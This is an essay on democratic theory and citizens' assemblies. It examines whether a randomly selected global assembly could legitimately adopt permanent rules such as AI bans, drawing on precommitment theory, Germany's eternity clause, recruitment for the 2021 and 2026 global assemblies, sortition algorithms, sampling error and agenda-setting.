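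Madison also disputed the idea that the living receive the earth without obligation. They inherit roads, farms and institutions as well as land, and they may owe something for them. Debt incurred to repel an invasion benefits people not yet born, who would otherwise grow up under the conqueror. He held that a generation should not leave its successors more burdens than benefits.

A ban that prevented an AI catastrophe could pass this test, since most of the people it saved would be future people. But while a debt ends when someone pays it off, a permanent ban would remain a burden even if the danger had passed, and a generation that found the burden greater than the benefits could not repeal it.

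Madison's strongest objection is that if every rule needs express consent, so does majority rule, and everyone would have to agree to it again whenever a child came of age. He saw no way around this except to infer assent from the absence of dissent. This is a good reply to Jefferson, but silence is evidence of assent only when speaking up could achieve something. Madison's theory therefore leads to much the same conclusion as Paine's about rules that nobody can repeal. Madison even hoped that Americans would keep Jefferson's principle in mind as a curb on "unjust or unnecessary burdens" on their successors.

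### Ulysses and his crew

Modern defenders of entrenchment describe it as self-binding, or precommitment. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. In 1979 the political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard model of precommitment, in which a person restricts his later choices because he expects to be unable to make them well. A people might likewise entrench its principles while calm to protect them from a later panic, and an assembly might do this for humanity before the race for AI gets worse.

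Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asked how government by consent could be compatible with a convention that pre-empts the consent of later generations. As Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answers that people can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. By making the procedure hard to reopen, the founders make it possible for later generations to act. St. John, in a review titled *Passions and Constraint* after Holmes's later book, stresses that Holmes values restraints on the majority for what they do for democracy. A fixed election date, for instance, restricts a government but lets voters remove it. This is a convincing defence of lasting procedures, but it gives much less support to a permanent decision about what people may build or who owns the stars.

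The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to comparing a society with Ulysses. As Kis reports the argument, Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will cloud his judgment, but a later majority that rejects the founders' view may be as sane as they were, because people disagree about rights in good faith. Judges also differ from Ulysses' crew, because they have to interpret abstract principles rather than follow an exact order. An AI system enforcing a charter would have to interpret its principles too, perhaps for cases that the founders never imagined. Waldron also pointed out that panics are short, so a delay before a law takes effect would deal with them.

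Kis accepts that societies differ from Ulysses but still defends precommitment, arguing that rational people who disagree have reason to commit themselves to whichever procedure is most likely to reach good decisions. He also fairly points out that Waldron's objections would count equally against elected parliaments, whose members use their own judgment and may disagree with the voters. But if a procedure is entrenched because it decides better than the alternatives, the reason for entrenching it disappears when somebody finds a better procedure.

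Elster himself came to doubt the comparison. Elster (2000) explains in the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* that a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip changed his mind. Seip thought political actors want to bind other people, never themselves. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

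*Ulysses Unbound* quotes an early version of the analogy from Spinoza, who cited the kings of Persia in the Book of Daniel. Not even the king could repeal a Persian law once he had made it. The story also shows how a king's power to bind himself can be used against somebody else. Officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade King Darius to sign an irrevocable decree against praying to anyone but the king. Darius regrets the decree and spends the day trying to save Daniel, but then has to throw him to the lions. Ulysses chose better than Darius, partly because his crew untied him once the ship had passed the island.

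Rubenfeld, in *Reading the Constitution as spoken*, argues that a people can govern itself only over time, by living up to lasting commitments. He rejects the assumption that self-government means following the will of the people at one particular moment. According to a summary of *Freedom and Time*, the book in which he developed this idea, he extends it to human freedom in general. This is partly right, since a person who reconsidered every promise each morning would never accomplish much. But people live up to a commitment only if they could have broken it. Someone locked in a room isn't keeping a promise to stay there, and if machines prevented a people from repealing a rule, that people wouldn't be keeping a commitment to it.

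The founders may also be wrong about what deserves protection. People often entrench rights to stop later generations from backsliding, but Dorf (2012) observes that "rot is in the eye of the beholder", since earlier Americans might have seen many of today's cherished values as decadent. In 1861, two thirds of each house of the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war, but only a few states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant.

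### The German clause that nobody may amend

The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 735 past and present constitutions and found that 28% had clauses that forbid amendment. More than 100 constitutions use such clauses to protect a republic, and some use them to protect a monarchy.

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law is the best-known example. It prohibits amendments that would affect the country's division into states, the states' role in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Its drafters had seen the danger of an unlimited power of amendment in March 1933, when the Reichstag, with its Communist members under arrest or in hiding, used the two-thirds majority needed for constitutional change to let Hitler's government make laws by itself.

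Few people adopted the clause. The state parliaments in the western occupation zones sent 65 voting delegates, four of them women, to a Parliamentary Council, which approved the Basic Law in May 1949 by 53 votes to 12. The American, British and French military governors consented, and every state parliament except Bavaria's ratified the text. There was no referendum. East Germans came under the Basic Law in 1990, after their elected parliament voted to join the Federal Republic.

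The body that wrote Germany's eternity clause was smaller than most citizens' assemblies, yet the clause still binds about 83 million people, and hardly anybody calls it a tyranny. It is probably the best precedent a defender of permanent commitments could cite. The clause mostly protects people's ability to keep governing themselves, though it also rules out abolishing the states, which a reasonable majority might someday want to do.

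The clause is also less rigid than it looks. Judges decide what it means, and in 1970 a divided Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance. The court has never struck down an amendment under the clause. Under Article 146, the Basic Law ends when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, although lawyers disagree about whether that constitution would have to respect the protected principles. Germans have had more than seventy years to accept or resist the arrangement, and its authority today surely owes more to them than to the 65 delegates.

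### When nobody decides

Even if the living make no permanent commitments, the future can become fixed without anyone approving it. If no assembly or government acts, a company may publish a dangerous model that nobody can recall, or a small group may use AI to seize power and keep it. Whoever reaches other star systems first may own them indefinitely, and human extinction would deprive later generations of every choice.

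This reply defeats any flat rule against making permanent decisions, since people can't obey such a rule by doing nothing. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes a related lock-in paradox, in which the world may have to lock in some institutions to stop anybody from locking in a complete set of values. Jefferson's position then holds only as a comparative rule that the living should prefer whichever available course of action leaves later people most able to decide for themselves.

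Some commitments keep options open, such as guaranteeing elections, preserving seeds of rare plants or preventing any one group from controlling all the world's armed forces. Others close options, such as dividing up the galaxy or permanently fixing which beings may vote. Article 28 keeps options open even though it was meant to be permanent.

However, keeping options open can harm people alive today. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would soon cure some of the diseases that kill them, a ten-year delay would mean irreversible losses for the people who died of those diseases in the meantime. Delay therefore needs a justification too, and concern for future people's choices may not be enough.

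### Whether a permanent ban keeps options open

A ban on AI systems above some level of capability is a hard case because it closes one option to protect many others. Suppose, for illustration, that such systems have a 90% chance of being safe, with benefits worth 100, and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, with harms of 2,000. Building them now is worth 90 minus 200, or −110 on average, so a permanent ban, worth zero, is better than building now. But a ban that people can lift if they learn that the systems are safe is worth up to 90, minus any losses from the delay.

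But later people may judge badly. Let *r* be the chance that they lift the ban even if the systems are dangerous. Ignoring losses from delay, the ban with a right of repeal is worth 90 − 200*r*, so a permanent ban is better only if *r* is above 45%. If the loss from the disaster were 20,000 instead, the threshold would fall to 4.5%. Later people would also have many opportunities to make the mistake. With a 1% chance of a wrongful repeal in each decade, the chance of at least one wrongful repeal over a thousand years is about 63%.

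This is the best case for making a ban permanent, and it can't be dismissed when the possible disaster is extinction. But the present generation would be estimating the probabilities when it knows least about the technology. If it overestimates the danger, every later generation loses the benefits. Requiring large majorities, long delays and repeated votes can make a mistaken repeal less likely without ruling out a correct one. And an enforcement system strong enough to stop everyone on Earth from ever building a particular machine could probably stop them from doing many other things.

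A ban therefore keeps options open if it prevents something irreversible and later generations can lift it. If they cannot lift it, someone might still defend the ban as necessary for survival, but could no longer claim that it leaves the choice to those generations.

MacAskill's proposal for a long reflection is meant to postpone such choices. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, debating what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. The proposal accounts for how often people have been wrong about morality. But someone would have to restrain everybody who didn't want to wait. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that this would require a powerful world government, which might never give up its power. MacAskill's own warning about leaders who use ten secure years to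 gain twenty more also applies to whoever enforces a reflection. An assembly that approved one would also have to decide who could end it.

### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

Several countries have appointed officials to represent future generations. Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 and let the post lapse after one term. Wales has a commissioner, established under a 2015 law, who can advise and review but not veto. The Israeli case shows that such posts are vulnerable because only present people can defend them.

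Researchers in Japan have tried having ordinary people represent future generations. In Future Design, which the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo helped to develop, some participants imagine themselves as members of a later generation and negotiate on its behalf. Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues tested the idea in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). Groups of three played a game in sequence, each standing for one generation. A group could take a larger payment that reduced what later groups could earn, or a smaller, sustainable one that left later earnings intact. When one member spoke for future generations, 60% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% when no one did.

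Researchers and local officials in the town of Yahaba tried the method on real planning. Some groups of residents deliberated as themselves and others as people living in 2060, and the two sides then negotiated what the town should do.

These results are a good reason to have someone in an assembly speak for imagined future people, since one such participant can apparently change what a group chooses. But in the experiments, it was obvious that later groups would want more money. Nobody knows whether people in 2126 will want digital minds to vote. A participant who speaks for them is guessing, and they can't correct or dismiss him. So the method can improve an assembly's judgment, but it doesn't give the assembly any authority from future people.

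An assembly's considered opinion might at least last longer than an ordinary poll answer. The follow-up to America in One Room, the 2019 gathering of voters in Dallas, provides some evidence of lasting effects. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), James Fishkin, Valentin Bolotnyy and colleagues reported that about a year later the participants still differed from the control group in both how they intended to vote and how they voted. They attributed this to greater political engagement. That is impressive for one long weekend, but it doesn't mean people kept every opinion they had formed on immigration or health care.

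A year is also very short compared with the decades over which moral opinions can change. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021 the figure was 94%. A few weekends of deliberation might have moved a sample of the 1958 public some way towards the later view, but it is hard to believe they would have moved it most of the way. Nobody can say which common opinions of the 2020s most people will reject in sixty years.

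### Asking again

The natural remedy is to draw a new assembly every so often and let it decide whether to keep the rule. The new members would include people who were children, or not yet born, when their predecessors met. They would also know how the rule had worked in practice.

Rules that need renewal can last a long time. The Parliament of 1689 promised obedience to William and Mary for ever, but its Mutiny Act authorized the army's system of discipline for only a few months. Later Parliaments renewed the act, with a few gaps, for almost two centuries, and Parliament still has to pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years. New York asks its voters every twenty years whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution, and they voted no in 1977, 1997 and 2017. These examples support Otsuka's view that regular opportunities for change need not cause upheaval.

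However, a renewal can fail by chance if a small sample makes the decision. Suppose 55% of humanity would favour keeping a ban after deliberation. A random assembly of 100 people would still fail to produce a majority for it about 18% of the time. With a new assembly every twenty years, the ban would have a 64% chance of losing at least one of its first five votes. If ending the ban required two rejections in a row, a few years apart, the chance of an accidental repeal at each review would fall to about 3%.

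The default when an assembly reaches no decision should depend on which mistake people could undo. A rule that gives someone a privilege, such as ownership of a star system, should lapse unless an assembly renews it, because whoever holds the privilege will fight any repeal. A ban on publishing dangerous models should continue until somebody lifts it, because even a week without it could cause irreversible harm. Madison's fear of an interregnum applies much more to the ban than to the privilege.

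New members would still be somewhat influenced by the old decision. They would have grown up under the ban and might never have seen the technology it prohibits. The agency enforcing the ban would supply much of the evidence about whether it was still necessary. Limited, supervised research and advisers who don't work for the agency would help later members judge the ban for themselves.

A commitment that each new assembly can end is not permanent, however long it lasts, and some people will see that as a defect because they want the assurance permanence gives. A country that gives up its most advanced AI programme may want a promise that its rivals will never restart theirs, and a promise open to review every twenty years is worth less to it. But the country mostly needs enough warning to protect itself if its rivals change their minds. A long notice period, with inspections throughout,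 would provide that without deciding the matter for people who haven't been born.

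## How far one hundred or one thousand people can represent eight billion

People have reason to listen to a global assembly mainly because its members resemble the rest of the world, whether it advises, drafts or decides, and whether it meets once or every twenty years. A simple random sample is a useful starting point for judging how close that resemblance can get, although no organizer has achieved one. In such a sample, everyone on Earth has the same chance of selection and everyone selected agrees to take part.

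### Luck in a perfect sample

Even a perfectly drawn random sample can differ from the population by chance. If a share *p* of the population holds an opinion, the share holding it in a random sample of *n* people will be within about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p* in 95% of samples. This margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, at 9.8 percentage points for 100 people and 3.1 points for 1,000. So if humanity were split 50–50 on a ban, an assembly of 100 could easily divide 58 to 42.

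The accuracy of a random sample hardly depends on the size of the population, so 1,000 people can represent eight billion about as accurately as they can represent one large city. This is why a global assembly isn't obviously absurd. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

Random samples often include no one from a small group. If a group makes up a share *g* of humanity, the chance that a sample of *n* people includes none of its members is (1 − *g*)ⁿ. A group with 1% of the world's people, or 80 million, is missing from 37% of samples of 100. A country with 0.1%, or eight million, is missing from about 90% of them. In samples of 1,000, the larger group is almost certain to appear, but the country is still missing from 37%.

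An assembly can have a majority in favor of a rule that most of humanity would not support. Suppose 45% of humanity would support a permanent rule after hearing the arguments. A random sample of 100 people would still contain at least 51 supporters about 13% of the time. With 1,000 people, the chance falls below one in a thousand. A 13% risk may be tolerable if the assembly only gives advice, but it is high if the assembly is deciding on a rule that nobody can repeal.

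Organizers could lower the risk by holding several assemblies at once, with separate draws and no contact between them. If the rule needed a majority in each of three assemblies of 100, the chance of approving it by mistake would fall from 13% to about 0.25%. But popular rules would also fail more often. A rule that 55% of humanity would support has an 82% chance of winning in one assembly, but only about a 55% chance in all three.

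Requiring a two-thirds majority in a single assembly works in a similar way. A rule with 45% support would almost never get 67 votes out of 100, but even a rule with 60% support would get that many only about 9% of the time. This caution is probably right for a permanent rule, as it is with a double majority in a referendum.

Holding several separate assemblies is also the only way to learn how much their results vary. They probably vary more than the formula for the margin of error implies. The formula treats each member as an independent observation, but people who deliberate together influence one another, and one eloquent member can persuade a whole room.

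Repeating an assembly doesn't remove errors that all the assemblies share. Suppose the same rule has 45% support, but 4% of its supporters accept an invitation compared with 3% of its opponents. Supporters then make up 52% of the volunteers. A random sample of 100 volunteers has a majority for the rule about 63% of the time, and three separate samples all do so about 25% of the time, roughly a hundred times as often as without the bias. Larger assemblies are more likely to produce the false majority, which would appear in 91% of samples of 1,000 volunteers. A slanted briefing that every assembly reads could also push them all toward the same wrong result.

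### How the 2021 assembly found its members

There is no list of the world's people from which to draw names, so the organizers of the 2021 climate assembly drew places instead. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, they used NASA data on population density to pick 100 points on the map by lottery, giving areas with more people a higher chance of selection. Curato and colleagues add that a cap prevented populous countries from getting too many points. Outsiders could check this stage because, according to the same source, the organizers published their code and streamed a live draw on Facebook.

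The organizers then looked for a community host near each point, such as a library, a sports club or a faith group. They found hosts through an open call, their own professional networks and cold calls. Each host had to recruit four to six possible members within 200 kilometres of the point. A circle of that radius is almost as large as Greece, so hosts had wide choice over whom to ask. The organizers recommended talking to people in the street and knocking on doors, because these methods also reach people without a mobile phone or formal address.

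This produced a pool of 675 people. In a second lottery, a computer program chose one person for each point so that the 100 members together would match the world's population on several traits. Curato and colleagues compare the results with the targets:

| Trait | Target | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Aged under 25 | 20.6% | 20% |
| Aged 25 to 39 | 30.1% | 31% |
| Aged 40 to 59 | 31.1% | 32% |
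| Aged 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Never attended school, or left before 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left school between 12 and 19 | 51.5% | 47% |
| Left education at 20 or over | 16.0% | 21% |
| Consider climate change a global crisis | 58.9% | 60% |
| Do not consider it a global crisis | 33.1% | 32% |
| Don't know | 8.0% | 8% |

Apart from a surplus of highly educated people, the match is very close. It is closer than a simple random sample would usually achieve, since the number of women in a random 100 typically differs from the expected number by about five. The quotas produced the match, so the table is good evidence that the second lottery worked as intended, but it can't show whether the 50 women thought like other women.

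The geographical results were less even. China and India had 18 members each, in line with their populations. By Curato and colleagues' count, the points fell in 49 of the 193 countries that the UN recognizes. Those 49 contain about 78% of the world's people, so about 1.7 billion people lived in countries without a member. Japan and Mexico, with more than 120 million people each, got no points, while Singapore, with about six million, got one. A simple random draw of 100 would miss a country of Japan's size about a fifth of the time, so these results don't mean that anything went wrong.

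No point landed on a Pacific island, or in Haiti or the Bahamas, although these are among the places that climate change threatens most. The Pacific islands other than Papua New Guinea have only about three million people, so a draw of 100 weighted by population would miss them all about 96% of the time, and a draw of 1,000 would miss them all more than two thirds of the time.

A country's members also reveal little about what the country thinks. Even if the 18 Indian members had been a perfect random sample of Indians, the margin of error for Indian opinion would have been about 23 percentage points. Most of the 49 countries had only one member.

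### When hosts recruited people they knew

The organizers' rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a member, so that hosts wouldn't recruit their own acquaintances. But in interviews with Curato and colleagues, some members described their hosts as friends. Others knew their hosts from language courses or had worked with them in civil society groups.

Hosts often had good reasons for breaking the rule. Covid-19 lockdowns made it impossible to knock on doors in many places. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about an online political event. One host in a Latin American city thought approaching people in the street was too dangerous and said that members had to be people one already knew. Other hosts worked far from their assigned point, or struggled to find elderly people and people who didn't believe in climate change. Many had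 little time, so some looked among their contacts for people who fitted the required profile.

Curato and colleagues argue that recruiting through contacts favours people who already have ties to campaign groups and charities, which goes against the fairness a lottery is supposed to provide. But they also recognise that in a close-knit community everyone may know the host, so it may be unreasonable to expect a lottery among strangers there.

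The second view is a fair defence of the hosts, but it doesn't make a margin of error meaningful, because that requires knowing each person's chance of selection. Where a host asked only friends and contacts, nobody else could be selected. Those friends and contacts may also have differed from their neighbours in ways the quotas didn't cover. For example, someone who knows a charity worker may be more inclined to trust international organizations, which would matter a great deal if an assembly had to decide whether to give such an organization permanent control over AI.

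The personal ties may also have helped keep members in the assembly. Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly* records that 98 of the 100 members completed the process, which is impressive for 68 hours of meetings. Members of other assemblies often drop out before the first session. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least schooling dropped out at higher rates than others.

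Dropouts can undo the quotas that organizers worked to meet. Assos and colleagues propose using records of past assemblies to estimate who is likely to leave, then choosing stand-ins who could best restore the balance. In 2021, hosts provided translation, transport and internet access, and members may also have been reluctant to let down a host they knew.

### What changed in 2026

The organizers of the food and climate assembly kept the two lotteries but changed the odds. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* explains that the draw of 105 points gave everyone in the world a near-equal chance of selection, with three adjustments: numbers were capped for each country and UN region, members had to come from at least 60 countries, and the most climate-vulnerable countries had a slightly higher allowance. Hosts then recruited five to ten people per point instead of four to six, which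 gave the second lottery a larger pool.

It is less clear whether the hosts' recruitment methods improved. Global Citizens' Assembly describes Anna Mbabazi, a Ugandan farmer who joined after being invited by phone to apply. Her case doesn't show how most hosts recruited, but the 2021 organizers had preferred to recruit people on the street and at their doors because phones leave some people out.

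Favouring vulnerable places fits a suggestion by Curato and colleagues that the people most affected by a decision might deserve more say in it. This is reasonable for a discussion of climate change, and it reduces the chance that people facing the worst floods and droughts will be absent. But it also means that the view of most assembly members is no longer an estimate of the view of most people in the world.

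Suppose vulnerable countries have 20% of the world's people but 30% of the seats. If 70% of their people and 45% of everyone else support a proposal, the world is evenly divided, but the assembly is expected to favour it by 52.5% to 47.5%. Organizers could correct a vote by weighting members' ballots to match population shares. They couldn't do the same for a text that members had negotiated, because the extra members would already have influenced the discussion.

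An assembly on AI would have to decide who counts as most affected without an equivalent of a climate-risk map to consult. People whose jobs AI could replace have a claim to extra seats, and so do people in countries without AI companies, who would have to live with rules made elsewhere. Choosing between these claims can't be left to a lottery because it is a political decision.

The 2026 assembly was also much smaller than its backers had intended. Democracy Without Borders reported an earlier plan for 300 members, and the 2021 organizers had hoped for 1,000 in future. The Global Citizens' Assembly now defends a membership of about 100 by arguing that smaller groups have better conversations. That is probably true, but a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Ten assemblies of 100 could keep the conversations small and reduce the combined margin to about three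 points, though they would need a thousand hosts.

### Choosing from the people who say yes

National and local assemblies usually invite thousands of people chosen at random, then select a panel from those who accept. This avoids relying on hosts' contacts, but few people accept. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical response rates at 2% to 5%. University graduates are more likely to accept, so a plain lottery among the volunteers would usually pick too many graduates.

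Stratified selection uses quotas to correct for volunteers who don't match the population, but it has to give them unequal chances of a seat. Suppose 120 of 200 volunteers are graduates, and a panel of 20 should have only five graduates to match the population. Each graduate then has about a 4% chance of a seat, while everybody else has about a 19% chance. Real panels have quotas for several traits at once, and it can be difficult even for a computer to find one group that meets them all.

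Older programs filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a problem with the quotas later. Flanigan and colleagues tested the program then used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits assemblies. They found that it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, especially people with many traits that were common among the volunteers.

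Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, calculates everyone's chances before drawing anyone:

1. It finds some panels that satisfy all the quotas.
2. It assigns each panel a probability so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on.
3. It looks for another valid panel that would make the chances more equal, adds it and recalculates. It stops when no further panel would help.
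4. It draws one panel at random, using the final probabilities.

In one case, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The older program gave the volunteer least likely to be chosen a chance of at most 0.03%, while LEXIMIN gave every volunteer at least 2.6%. Organizers can also use the result to hold a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, they listed 1,000 possible panels, numbered 000 to 999, and used lottery machines to choose the three digits. Volunteers could see in advance how many of the panels they were on.

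However, this kind of fairness covers only the people who volunteered. The 95% or more who ignored the invitation have no seats, and quotas can only partly make up for their absence. A quota gives a better chance of a seat to somebody who left school at 14 and answers an official letter about AI, but that person may still be unusual among people who left school at 14. Likewise, the second lottery in 2021 could have been fair to all 675 people in the pool and still have left out everybody no host had approached.

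LEXIMIN is vulnerable to volunteers who lie about their traits, as Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*. Someone who guesses which traits are scarce in the pool can claim to have them and, in the worst case, guarantee themselves a seat. Attitudes are especially easy to fake. In 2021, about a third of the seats were for people who didn't see climate change as a global crisis, and hosts had trouble finding such people. If an assembly could make permanent rules for AI, a company would have good reason to coach volunteers to claim whatever attitude was scarce.

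An algorithm can prevent this by keeping the highest chance as low as possible, but it may then leave some volunteers with no chance. Baharav and Flanigan's compromise, Goldilocks, tries to avoid both extremes. In its basic form, it minimizes the sum of two ratios, the highest chance divided by the average and the average divided by the lowest. If all chances are equal, the sum is 2. If the average is 10% but chances range from 5% to 20%, the sum is 4. In most of the real cases they tested, Goldilocks came close to the best achievable result on both the highest and the lowest chance.

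A very odd panel can also meet the quotas. If the quotas require 50 women, 50 men, 50 people under 40 and 50 people over 40, a panel of 100 could meet them with 50 women under 40 and 50 men over 40. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out that algorithms such as LEXIMIN rely on a small number of possible panels, so some volunteers may almost always be chosen together or never together.

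Their alternative, MAXENTROPY, gives every panel that satisfies the quotas the same chance of being chosen. Organizers could do this by repeatedly drawing names at random until a panel met the quotas, but that would take far too long. The algorithm uses shortcuts to get the same result, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its panels tended to contain more varied combinations of traits. Its basic version makes individuals' chances of selection less equal than LEXIMIN does, though another version lets organizers set those chances first.

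De Azevedo and Gölz also removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, and checked whether the panels satisfied them anyway. Panels drawn by MAXENTROPY did so more often than panels drawn by the older fairness algorithms. This is important for an assembly on AI because organizers can't write a quota for every trait that may turn out to matter. But an algorithm can only choose from the people who volunteered, so if hardly any of them were religious, no method of drawing the panel would correct the shortage.

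### How much a panel's choice could cost everyone else

A panel that represents people imperfectly may still choose well on their behalf. In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) study how far a panel's choice can fall short of the best choice for the whole population. They treat people and options as points in space, where people like an option less the farther it is from them. The best option has the smallest total distance from everybody, and the panel picks the option with the smallest total distance from its own members.

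Metric distortion measures the loss. It is the total distance of the panel's choice, averaged over all the panels the lottery might produce, divided by the total distance of the best option. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost.

Suppose 60% of a population lives at one end of a ten-mile road and 40% at the other, and a clinic must go at one end. The average distance to it is 4 miles if they build it at the majority's end and 6 miles if they build it at the other. If one person chosen at random decides, the expected average is 4.8 miles, which is 1.2 times the best possible average. This ratio is called the distortion. If 101 random people decide by majority vote, the minority's end wins only about 2% of the time, and the distortion falls to about 1.01.

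Caragiannis and colleagues prove that distortion can never exceed 3 when everyone has an equal chance of a seat, even if the panel has only one member. The proof is short:

1. The panel's choice is at least as close to its members, in total, as the best option is. So the distance between those two options is at most twice the members' average distance from the best option.
2. Choosing the panel's option instead of the best one costs each person outside the panel at most the distance between the two.
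3. Because everyone is equally likely to be a member, the members' average distance from the best option is, over many draws, the same as the whole population's.
4. So the expected extra cost is at most twice the cost of the best option, which makes the total at most three times that cost.

A large enough panel drawn at random does much better than this limit, unless the number of options is enormous. With *m* options, a simple random panel can bring distortion down to 1 + *ε* with a number of members proportional to ln(*m*/*ε*)/*ε*². This number doesn't depend on the size of the population, and the number of options affects it only a little. For an *ε* of 0.1, going from 10 options to 1,000 doubles the number of members required.

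This is encouraging for an assembly of a few hundred people, but that distortion is an average over many possible draws, and a permanent rule might depend on only one. There is a tiny chance that a simple lottery could select 100 people all from the same fringe group. The Fair Greedy Capture algorithm rules out such panels by repeatedly forming a cluster of similar people and choosing one of them at random. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no panel of three or more that it chooses can have a distortion above 127. That is a weak guarantee, but a simple lottery's worst case grows with the population and would be in the millions for eight billion people.

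The proofs also assume that organizers can draw from the whole population and that everyone selected takes part, but assemblies recruit very differently. Choosing the option with the smallest total distance is also debatable, because a rule could have the smallest total by slightly benefiting billions of people even if it were disastrous for a small minority.

Caragiannis and colleagues tested the two lotteries on survey data from Austria and the United States. Both did well as panels grew, and Fair Greedy Capture did better. But the researchers judged how close people were by traits such as sex and education, assuming that people with similar traits want similar things.

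### Diverse people, similar arguments

The 2021 assembly gives reason to doubt that assumption. Curato and colleagues compared what members said in their small groups with the range of positions in academic work on climate politics. In most statements, members assumed that governments and new technology could deal with climate change without any great change to the economic system. One member, for example, hoped that electric cars and similar vehicles would make the future brighter. Some members also argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and owed more to poor ones.

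Members said little about adapting to climate change, even though many came from places that already have to. Nobody made a fundamental case against capitalism or economic growth, or denied that climate change was happening.

The absence of calls to end economic growth doesn't clearly make the assembly unrepresentative. Academics and activists may discuss the idea far more than most people do, so its absence could mean that few people support it. A better test would compare the members' views with a survey of the world's population. But rarity can't explain every absence, because a random sample of 100 people would miss a view held by one in twenty less than 1% of the time.

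The sceptics' silence is more puzzling, because 32 members had said before the assembly that climate change was not a global crisis. Some may have changed their minds as they learned more. Others may have kept quiet, especially since many members saw the assembly as a classroom and the facilitator as the teacher. Curato and colleagues also suspect that the expert material narrowed the discussion.

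The recruitment question may have been a poor measure of people's views on climate change. A person can support strong action and still reject the word "crisis", and many members felt they hadn't known enough about the subject to answer properly. If the question was flawed in this way, the assembly matched the world's answers to a survey question but not the disagreements behind them.

Matching an assembly to the population by traits such as sex and age does little to match its opinions, unless opinions closely follow those traits. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women support a rule. Reserving half of 100 seats for women would reduce the margin of error in estimating public support only from 9.8 percentage points to 9.6. If 90% of men and 10% of women supported the rule, the margin would fall to about 6 points, but few political questions divide men and women so sharply.

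Organizers could set quotas for opinions about AI, as they did for climate change, but they would have to know beforehand what people would disagree about. They might balance members who think AI is moving too fast against members who don't, and then find that members mainly disagree about whether to trust a world body to enforce a ban. They could at least check for this bias by asking members a wide range of questions on the first day, before they hear any evidence, and asking a much larger random sample of people the same questions at the same time. A large gap between the two sets of answers would show that recruitment had gone wrong.

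## Who controls the question, the evidence and the language

Even an assembly that mirrored humanity perfectly could reach opposite decisions depending on how its organizers arranged the votes. Suppose 99 members must choose between a permanent ban on some kind of AI, a moratorium that lapses unless a later assembly renews it, and no commitment at all. They fall into three equal groups:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
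|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Permanent ban | Renewable moratorium | No commitment |
| 33 | Renewable moratorium | No commitment | Permanent ban |
| 33 | No commitment | Permanent ban | Renewable moratorium |

A member might hold the last ranking, though it looks odd, if her first choice is for her country to keep its own AI programme and her second is for its rivals to be permanently bound too.

When the options are put to a vote two at a time, the ban beats the moratorium, the moratorium beats no commitment, and no commitment beats the ban, each by 66 to 33. The majority therefore has no consistent preference, a result voting theorists call a cycle.

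Suppose the chair holds two votes, and the winner of the first faces the remaining option in the second. The option held back for the second vote wins. A chair who wants the permanent ban therefore starts with the moratorium against no commitment. The moratorium wins that vote and then loses to the ban. The chair can also remove the option of no commitment from the ballot, and the ban then wins easily.

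Members who foresaw this could vote tactically. If the ban were held for the second vote, supporters of the moratorium could back no commitment in the first, because that option would then beat the ban, which they like least. But the order would still decide the result. If everybody votes tactically, the winner is whichever option beats the one held for the second vote, so a chair who correctly guesses whether members will vote tactically can still choose the outcome.

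For an ordinary law, a cycle does limited harm, because the 66 members who prefer no commitment to the ban can propose repealing it. If the ban is permanent, they can't. A simple protection is to hold all three head-to-head votes and adopt a permanent rule only if it beats both alternatives. The ban in this example would not be adopted, because it loses to no commitment.

Real proposals would differ in many ways at once, such as which systems they cover, how long they last and who enforces them. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when options vary along two or more dimensions, and people prefer whatever is closest to their own ideal, majority voting usually has no stable winner. A series of votes can then lead from any option to any other. Nobody running a real meeting knows the members' preferences well enough to exploit this fully, but a chair needs far less power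 than that to choose among three options.

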